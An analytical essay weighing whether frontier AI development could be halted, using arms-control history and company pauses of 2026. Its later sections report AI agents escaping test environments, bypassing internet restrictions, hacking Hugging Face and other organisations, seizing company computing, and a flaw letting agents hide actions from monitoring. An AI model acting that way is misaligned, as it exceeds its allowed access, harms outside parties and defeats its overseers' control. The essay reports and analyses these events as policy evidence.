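In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The public was alarmed about radioactive fallout, and scientists from both sides had agreed that remote sensors could detect most tests. But no treaty bound the three governments, and at the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing.

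The informal pause in nuclear testing favoured the side that was readier to end it. The Soviet Union prepared in secret and resumed first, on 1 September 1961. Two months later it set off the largest bomb in history, of about 50 megatons. The United States tested underground within two weeks of the Soviet restart, but took almost eight months to resume atmospheric tests.

The same three countries signed a partial ban in August 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They could not agree on how many inspections it would take to tell underground tests from earthquakes, so they left underground tests out. This solved the verification problem and most of the fallout problem but did little to slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out most of their nuclear tests after 1963.

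### Missiles and warheads

A proposal to freeze the superpowers' missile forces failed in 1964, but a similar one succeeded in 1972 in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without its permission. But SALT I limited launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries learned to fit several warheads to one missile, and each side's total of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

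The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of the same year did more to restrict new technology. It allowed each side 200 interceptors at two sites, later cut to 100 at one site, and banned developing or testing missile defences based at sea, in the air or in space. The treaty lasted 30 years. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration wanted several things from it, including stability and an advantage over the Soviet Union. Governments can therefore agree to the same limit for different reasons, even while they are still competing.

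The treaties on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) and strategic arms reduction (START) were the first to make large cuts. These are the numbers of warheads on deployed weapons, by each treaty's own counting rules:

| | US before | US after | Soviet Union or Russia before | Soviet Union or Russia after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **INF, 1987 to 1991** | About 430 | 0 | About 1,700 | 0 |
| **START I, 1990 to 2001** | 10,563 | 5,949 | 10,271 | 5,518 |
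| **New START, 2011 to 2022** | 1,800 | 1,420 | 1,537 | 1,549 |

Neither INF nor START I required anyone to dismantle the nuclear explosives themselves, so the cuts were easier to reverse than they look. Still, two enemies destroyed thousands of working missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

The Soviet Union's new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to spend less on weapons. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. If she is right, observers in the early 1980s had good reason to think the INF Treaty impossible but would have been proved wrong within a few years. The same uncertainty can also undermine arms control. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a banned missile. Russia suspended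 its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### A ban that one party secretly broke

The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme, using a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat as cover. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other agents, including genetically altered ones. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat.

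Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but they learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had cheated on a huge scale for well over a decade, largely through research in laboratories that looked civilian. An AI halt without strong verification could fail in the same way.

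The cheating did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, because its rivals still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A secret AI programme might give its owner a larger advantage, and a country that learned of it 17 years late would have no chance to respond.

Even prompt detection may not lead to a prompt response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington often keeps to an agreement long after its opponents have stopped, in order to protect the negotiating process. Two cases give this some support. In 1983 American officials spotted a Soviet radar that violated the ABM Treaty, and the United States stayed in the treaty while it complained. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it took five years to leave. Waiting worked in the first case, because Moscow admitted the violation in 1989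 and agreed to dismantle the radar. But a delay of five or six years would be far too long in Gan's model of an AI pause, which allows at most a year to respond.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman think states seldom limit their arms partly because inspectors who can see enough to rule out cheating may also see how to attack the country they are inspecting. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view because, without that risk, a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

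In their model, a deal can work only if monitoring catches cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose a secret programme lowers a state's payoff by 1 each month and has a 10% chance of success each month. Success is worth 50, and keeping the deal is worth 10.

1. A month of cheating has an expected gain of 4, which is 10% of 50, minus the cost of 1.
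2. If monitoring catches an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ, the state loses the deal with probability 0.1 + 0.9τ, because success would reveal the cheating too.
3. The expected loss is 10 times that probability. It is at least 4 if τ is at least one third, so monitoring must be at least that good.
4. If monitoring that catches more than a quarter of attempts would tempt the other side to attack, no level of monitoring is both good enough and safe enough.

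A faster programme needs much closer watching. If its monthly chance of success were 20%, τ would have to be 87.5%. But if inspection revealed only whether the state was complying, a deal would be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model however tempting it was to cheat. The design of inspections therefore matters more than the temptation.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it properly would have shown his enemies how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

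Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of armies and air forces partly because it would reveal how weak its defences were. The INF negotiators had a similar problem. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants. The final treaty limited where inspectors could go, and used a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

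Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their three groups of cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, though dangerous inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Their documents are good evidence that officials worried about the trade-off, but not that it was always the main obstacle. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be willing in principle to make a deal.

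Gan's model includes the resources that inspections use but not the security risk of what they expose, which is the only burden Coe and Vaynman consider. A real AI agreement would face both, so adding the security risk to Gan's model would probably shorten the sustainable pause.

### Three races that governments failed to stop

In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss slowing the naval race. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war. Britain would only promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, and the talks failed. Winston Churchill, who ran the navy, then proposed a "naval holiday" in which both countries would skip a year of battleship building, but Germany wasn't interested.

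Battleships were about as easy to count in 1912 as in 1922, so verification can't explain why only the later talks succeeded. This counts against Coe and Vaynman's theory as a complete explanation. In 1912, Britain and Germany disagreed about what Germany should get in return for limiting its fleet. Their race eased before the war anyway, as Britain kept its lead and Germany spent more on its army. By 1922, the war had destroyed Germany's naval power, the other navies were short of money, and everyone knew that the United States could outbuild them.

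The second failure began in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity. Its plants would be spread across several countries so that no country would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations, calling it "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

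*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Baruch made the experts' plan harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators, without a Security Council veto, and a survey of Soviet resources as the first step. The Americans could have completed the survey, abandoned the plan and kept their bombs. The Soviet Union proposed instead that everyone destroy their atomic weapons within three months, which would have disarmed only the United States. The Baruch Plan effectively failed that December, when the Soviet Union and Poland abstained from voting on it.

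Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons would have failed even without some of the obstacles it faced. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb and expected to have a monopoly for years. The Soviet Union saw foreign inspectors as a fundamental threat. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda, so better diplomacy probably wouldn't have been enough. More hopefully, Zaidi and Dafoe think fear of a technology can quickly turn a proposal that would normally seem naive into official policy. They warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case and think the reasoning of the people involved is more informative.

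The third failure, the American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, is the closest precedent for a halt to frontier AI. Nobody had built one, and physicists were not sure how. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of government advisers chaired by Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They argued that existing methods could detect a test, and that the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs if anyone broke the pledge.

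The government never made the offer. President Truman ordered the work to continue in January 1950, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build the bomb too. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and Zaidi and Dafoe date the Soviet one to November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design it, later wrote that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. He may well have been right, but the Americans didn't find out how Stalin would have responded to an offer.

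### Which cases get counted

The agreements in the table are a poor guide to how often arms control works. They are famous because governments signed them, and governments tend to sign limits that require little sacrifice or are easy to check. A few successes show that stopping a race is possible, but estimating the odds would require a list of every race that might have ended in a deal, including those where nobody proposed one.

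*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 kinds of military technology by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. Agreements are hardest to reach when military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors have to look closely and would see many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" and find that states reached almost no agreements in it. They place cyber weapons and drones in this zone and expect AI to join them. Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses, so states could accept inspections without revealing much else.

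Coe and Vaynman's forecast about AI seriously challenges arguments that rely on the nuclear precedent. But it mainly concerns limits on military uses of AI, which inspectors could enforce only if they knew what a system was for. A halt would ban all training above a certain size, so inspectors would not need to know its purpose. They mention a similar option from the 1920s. The great powers could have made mechanised armies easy to detect by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up cars and tractors. A halt to frontier AI would likewise make inspection easier but would give up some civilian benefits.

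### How far the analogy holds

Commercial demand is one of the biggest differences between AI and the weapons in these cases. Shipyards lost contracts in 1922, but no other industry needed battleships, and intermediate-range nuclear missiles had no private market. Zaidi and Dafoe note that governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI and businesses everywhere use it. The arms-control cases therefore give little guidance on overcoming economic resistance to a halt.

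Another difference is that most of the agreements limited quantities. A navy that secretly built one extra battleship would have gained only a small advantage. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less when countries already have many. A halt to frontier AI is more like a limit of zero, since a single secret model might be far more capable than any rival's. Additional nuclear weapons also add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's power.

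The ABM Treaty is a partial exception because it restricted the development of new kinds of defence, but both sides could see large radars and test launches from a distance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, and that experts have no comparable way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty that would permit safe models and ban dangerous ones. It is a weaker objection to a halt, which inspectors would verify mostly by counting chips and checking their use.

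An AI race may be easier to limit than the battleship race because governments could fear losing control of AI, whereas a battleship was no danger to the country that built it. That fear could make each government want to hold back if the others did, as in a stag hunt. But Hiroshima had already shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do, and governments do not yet have comparable proof of what AI could do.

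Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is cautiously optimistic about inspection. He finds that the strongest systems for checking nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, though they faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did fail. Iraq, for example, came close to a nuclear weapon while under inspection because inspectors concentrated on the sites it had declared. Baker concludes that with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems that nuclear inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing their owners' secrets, which governments can't yet do.

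All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and Baker recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments could quickly strengthen. The nuclear systems took decades to develop. The United States first proposed international control of atomic weapons in 1946, but the superpowers did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987.

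## What AI companies did after the 2023 call for a pause

AI companies have faced public calls to stop since March 2023. They carried on until 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made several short, partial pauses. These pauses show that a company can sometimes stop despite competition, but the record alone doesn't show whether competition is the reason they were all short.

### The letter and the six months after it

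On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk.

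Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wanted an indefinite stop and thought the letter asked for far too little. Timnit Gebru and other critics thought it drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Altman said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" and added that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time.

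OpenAI may therefore have spent part of those six months doing roughly what the letter asked, for its own reasons. No company released a model clearly better than GPT-4 before the six months ended, but frontier models take so long to develop that this isn't evidence of a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and released the first versions in December. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 took more than 20 times as much computation to train as GPT-4.

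Frontier models have kept improving since the 2023 call for a pause. On Epoch's capability index, GPT-4 scores 125.8, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by almost 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra.

The letter was a weak test of whether rivals can stop, since it asked for a voluntary pause without inspectors or penalties. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it, and it gave no company assurance that its rivals would pause too. No government imposed a moratorium, so the letter's failure provides little evidence about whether an enforced one would have worked.

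### Promises to stop under certain conditions

Companies instead began to publish conditions under which they would stop. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy any model they couldn't keep below those levels. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

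In principle, these promises address the hardest part of the lock-in claim, because they would stop a dangerous model before it did harm. But each company set its own thresholds and tested its own models, and nobody could penalise it for breaking its promises. The companies responded to rising danger mainly by adding safeguards. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with stricter protections. That is arguably how the policy was supposed to work, with stopping as the last resort.

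The Future of Life Institute asked for more in October 2025. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The ban had no end date, so it was closer to a halt than a pause. Hinton and Bengio signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. The statement also set no limit on any particular model, so a developer could ignore it when planning its next training run.

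Companies also made their promises depend on what their rivals did. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's original promise to pause applied regardless of what its rivals did, but Anthropic dropped it when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

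Anthropic's change of policy is some of the best evidence that competition keeps companies from stopping alone, because Anthropic was founded by people who worried about AI risk and it had made one of the strongest commitments to pause. It is much weaker evidence that companies couldn't stop together, because players in a stag hunt would also refuse to stop alone, even though they would all prefer to stop together.

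### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter. They have more leverage than most of the people who signed the 2023 letter, because frontier development seems to depend on so few people that a company would struggle if many of them refused to work, but signing a letter doesn't commit them to refusing. By mid-August, all the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company can endorse pacing without specifying what pace would be too fast.

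What the companies actually stopped in 2026 was more specific:

| Company and time | What it stopped | How long | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, by July | Internal access to a long-running model | Not stated | 20 July |
| OpenAI, from late July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
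| Anthropic, summer | External hacking evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | 31 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Up to 11 days | 25 September |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported | 28 September |
| Anthropic, November | Main training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | November |

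OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small pause in which the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI then used the failures to design new tests.

The first pause in training came after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let the work resume one job at a time as it added controls. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is a stage after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for doing well. OpenAI kept its largest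 planned run on hold longer, but continued smaller training runs and tests.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes the pause as slowing some of the most advanced training runs, not stopping all research, training or products. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

Astra was also an early test of whether OpenAI would keep a promise to stop. In August OpenAI said the model might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, OpenAI is supposed to stop further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many jobs involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, but other Astra training continued. It also began rewriting the framework. On 3 September it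 started releasing Astra to customers, with limits on the model's hacking abilities.

When a model seemed to reach the level at which OpenAI had promised to stop, the company stopped part of the work for a few weeks and began revising the promise. Axios notes that most of the document containing the promise dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, so a revision may well have been justified. But rivals can't take much assurance from a rule that a company can rewrite the first time it becomes inconvenient.

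### Anthropic's partial pause

According to Axios, Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its own models had broken into outside organisations. Anthropic may therefore already have paused some training when it argued that it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's.

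Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, compares the two companies' responses. Both stopped the activities that had let their models attack outsiders, or could let them do so again, but continued some of the work that made their models more capable. Each was responding to its own safety problems rather than agreeing to hold back so that a rival could do the same.

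### Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate on the pace of development, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also supported a slowdown. These endorsements from direct competitors make it harder to argue that every leading company wants to race regardless of what the others do. But the companies agreed most readily to outside evaluators, the step that would do least to change their relative positions. Evaluators slow a company down only if they find something that makes it stop.

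Mark Zuckerberg was less willing to support an industry-wide slowdown. He implied that it wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump also opposed a slowdown, so the companies couldn't expect the federal government to impose one on a reluctant competitor.

Some people who take the danger seriously still see a reason to keep going. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI, by securing infrastructure and stopping rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He also warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness, and thought that racing at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. Like Bessent's similar argument about cyberattacks, Pachocki's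 argument is stronger against stopping alone than against a joint halt.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published six days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI committed to slowing or stopping if the risk became unacceptable. OpenAI itself would decide whether the risk had reached that point, and it soon had occasion to do so.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped the run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume this work once it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences further, but it decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the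 training rewards had correctly penalised the behaviour.

This pause was broader than the July one because it also covered evaluation and much of the internal use of the models. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI safety lead, as saying that all inference for the most capable models had stopped. But OpenAI's products stayed available.

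OpenAI's incident report dates the incident to 20 September and attributes the pause to the escape that day. OpenAI later said that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which is consistent with that date. However, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on 2 September. The Associated Press story *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) links the pause to incidents from the summer that OpenAI disclosed on the same day as the pause.

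OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then extended the pause to its other work, and announced the wider pause on 25 September. The wider pause therefore lasted between six and 11 days, probably a little under 11.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. According to The Tribune, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so the pause also made other people's software safer. The public did not learn until 23 October, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that the pause was over.

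OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This probably had a more direct commercial cost than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up a product it was about to sell. But shelving a release doesn't slow development if the company keeps using the model, or what it learned from it, to build the next one.

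### What the pauses cost

The July and September pauses add up to about 25 days, roughly a seventh of the six months that the 2023 letter asked for. If both had stopped OpenAI's progress completely, the company would have lost about one point on Epoch's index, at the rate the frontier rose between GPT-5 and Astra. That is well within the index's margin of error, so nobody could detect pauses this short by looking at later models.

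On the other hand, some of OpenAI's most advanced training was on hold for 25 days, at least a third of the 73 days between 20 July, when OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack, and 1 October, when it resumed training. If OpenAI kept pausing that often, its progress would slow substantially, and it expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The financial cost is unclear. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) includes an outside estimate of $4–15 million, but that covers investigating the Hugging Face attack, not the pause. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. The monitoring continues after training resumes, so over a year or two it could slow the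 company more than the pauses did.

How much a pause sets a company back depends on how close its nearest rival is. American companies are thought to lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and a month is a modest share of that lead. But OpenAI also competes with other American companies, several of which have models near the top. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company with a close rival has little room for caution, so short pauses are about what one would expect from companies this close together.

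### Did anyone else slow down?

No rival is known to have paused in response to OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's summer pause followed its own incidents, and its November postponement came after OpenAI had resumed.

But OpenAI's pauses hardly gave rivals a chance to respond. The company announced the two-week pause only after it had ended. It announced the second one during the pause, but resumed within a week and didn't disclose this for another three weeks. In that time, a rival relying on OpenAI's public statements might have thought training was still paused. A company that wanted others to join a pause would need to announce it in advance, say what would end it and let somebody verify it.

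So far, outsiders have been able to check very little. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI is also the main source for the dates and scope of the pauses.

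### Two readings of the same pauses

On the hopeful reading, the pauses show that stopping is possible. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in about ten weeks, even though it had close competitors and no law required it to. It permanently abandoned one model's training and shelved another that was nearly ready for release. Anthropic then postponed a flagship training run for longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. If companies can pause alone, they could presumably do more under a rule that also bound their rivals.

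On the pessimistic reading, competition allows only short pauses. The companies paused after their models had attacked outsiders or escaped, when continuing might have brought lawsuits or regulation, so pausing may have been in their commercial interest. They kept selling their products, continued smaller-scale research and decided for themselves when to restart. Such limited pauses don't show that the companies would stop frontier development altogether. Anthropic's February policy supports this reading because it makes the company's willingness to pause depend on having a lead.

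The length of the pauses doesn't show how long competition would have allowed them to last. A company resumes either when it has finished its repairs or when competition forces it to, whichever comes first. If OpenAI resumed on 1 October because its repairs were finished, competition would have allowed a pause of at least 11 days, and perhaps 11 months. If it rushed the repairs because rivals were gaining on it, 11 days was close to the limit. OpenAI's account supports the first explanation, but OpenAI would have good reason to give that account either way.

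To separate the two, researchers would need a control group, such as companies that had similar accidents but no close rivals, and no such companies exist. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't help much, because they are rivals. Comparing 2023 with 2026 doesn't help either, because the models, the amount of money involved and the evidence of danger all changed at once. Without a control group, nobody knows whether the frontier would have advanced even faster without the 2023 letter.

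The public record is also incomplete, which may hide the effect of competition. Companies can choose which pauses to disclose, and a company that considered pausing but decided against it because of competition would have little reason to say so. If that happens often, the record makes stopping look easier than it is.

Nobody has tried a joint pause, which is the case that matters most for lock-in, and even a perfect record of companies pausing alone would not cover it. Anthropic's November postponement could still provide some evidence about pausing alone. If it continues well beyond six weeks while competitors keep training, it will be hard to argue that competition allows only very short pauses.

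## Whether an AI disaster could restore the option to halt

The company pauses of 2026 followed accidents with no known deaths. The most common reply to the lock-in claim is that a much worse accident would change people's minds and make a collective halt possible again. AI researchers use the term "warning shot" for a harmful but survivable AI incident that reveals a larger danger. Past disasters suggest that a warning shot could restore the political will for a halt within months, especially if somebody already had a plan. But it couldn't restore the technical means of enforcing a halt if those were already gone.

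### How disasters change policy

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws the government's attention to a problem. In his account, policy depends on three separate streams: problems competing for attention, solutions that experts have worked out, and political conditions such as elections, lobbying and the national mood. A focusing event can open a window in which advocates connect the three by offering a finished solution to politicians who suddenly want one.

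*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains how Thomas Birkland later tightened the definition. For Birkland, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand whether an event will change anything.

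Many disasters lead to little policy change. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but rarely lead to new laws, because opposing groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) finds that after a disaster some groups try to draw more attention to the issue while others try to contain it. According to DeLeo and his co-authors, a single event seldom creates an opportunity for reform. More often, the opportunity comes after several events involving the same problem.

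Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, then loses interest as it learns what the solutions would cost. But a law can outlast the alarm. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, and the Oil Pollution Act that followed 17 months later changed how the United States prevents spills. Advocates of an AI halt might need only one period of public alarm to start it, but they would have to maintain an expensive policy for years after most people had stopped being afraid.

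### Four disasters and the plans that existed beforehand

| Event | Proposal that already existed | What governments did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Moratoriums on new reactors | The US regulator stopped licensing new plants for about a year | Months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Guidelines on reporting accidents and giving help | Two treaties on the same subjects | 5 months |
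| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A direct line between leaders and a draft partial test ban | The hotline agreement and the 1963 test ban | 8 and 9 months |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | National pandemic plans | Emergency relief, then a World Health Organization agreement | Months, then over 5 years |

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down but released little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could stop licensing new plants without a new law. Anti-nuclear campaigners wanted a broader moratorium, but the House of Representatives rejected a short one later that year, and more than 40 reactors started operating after the accident. Utilities stopped ordering new reactors, but orders had already collapsed several years earlier for economic reasons, so people overstate the accident's role in ending the American nuclear boom.

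Chernobyl was far worse, and it led countries to opposite decisions. Italy held a referendum the next year and had closed all its reactors by 1990, while France kept building. The Soviet Union restarted the undamaged reactors at Chernobyl, and the last of them ran until 2000. Governments quickly agreed on treaties about reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond, but neither treaty stopped any country from running reactors. An AI halt would need the United States and China to react to a disaster in the same way, and Chernobyl is a reason to doubt that they would.

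The Cuban missile crisis did very little physical damage, but it showed both leaders how close they had come to nuclear war. Some of their messages had taken hours to arrive, which showed the need for a hotline. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft of the partial test ban two months before the crisis, so the negotiators already had a text. The arms race still continued, and the Soviet Union built up its missile forces until they matched America's.

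According to the LessWrong post *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues counted 11 American laws passed in response between March and August 2020. Congress passed the first within two days of its introduction, but all 11 dealt with the effects of the pandemic rather than with preventing the next one. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States.

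Four famous cases can't show how often disasters change policy. But in the two cases that produced treaties, somebody had already worked out the proposal, which fell far short of a halt. The more demanding plan, a moratorium after Three Mile Island, failed in Congress. The LessWrong post similarly warns that when governments have an opening to act, they often adopt whatever policy is ready and seems easy.

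Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima is the main exception, but even it partly fits the pattern, because the government was largely returning to a phase-out that parliament had passed in 2002.

### What happened in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell said the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing, and that something similar could happen in financial markets.

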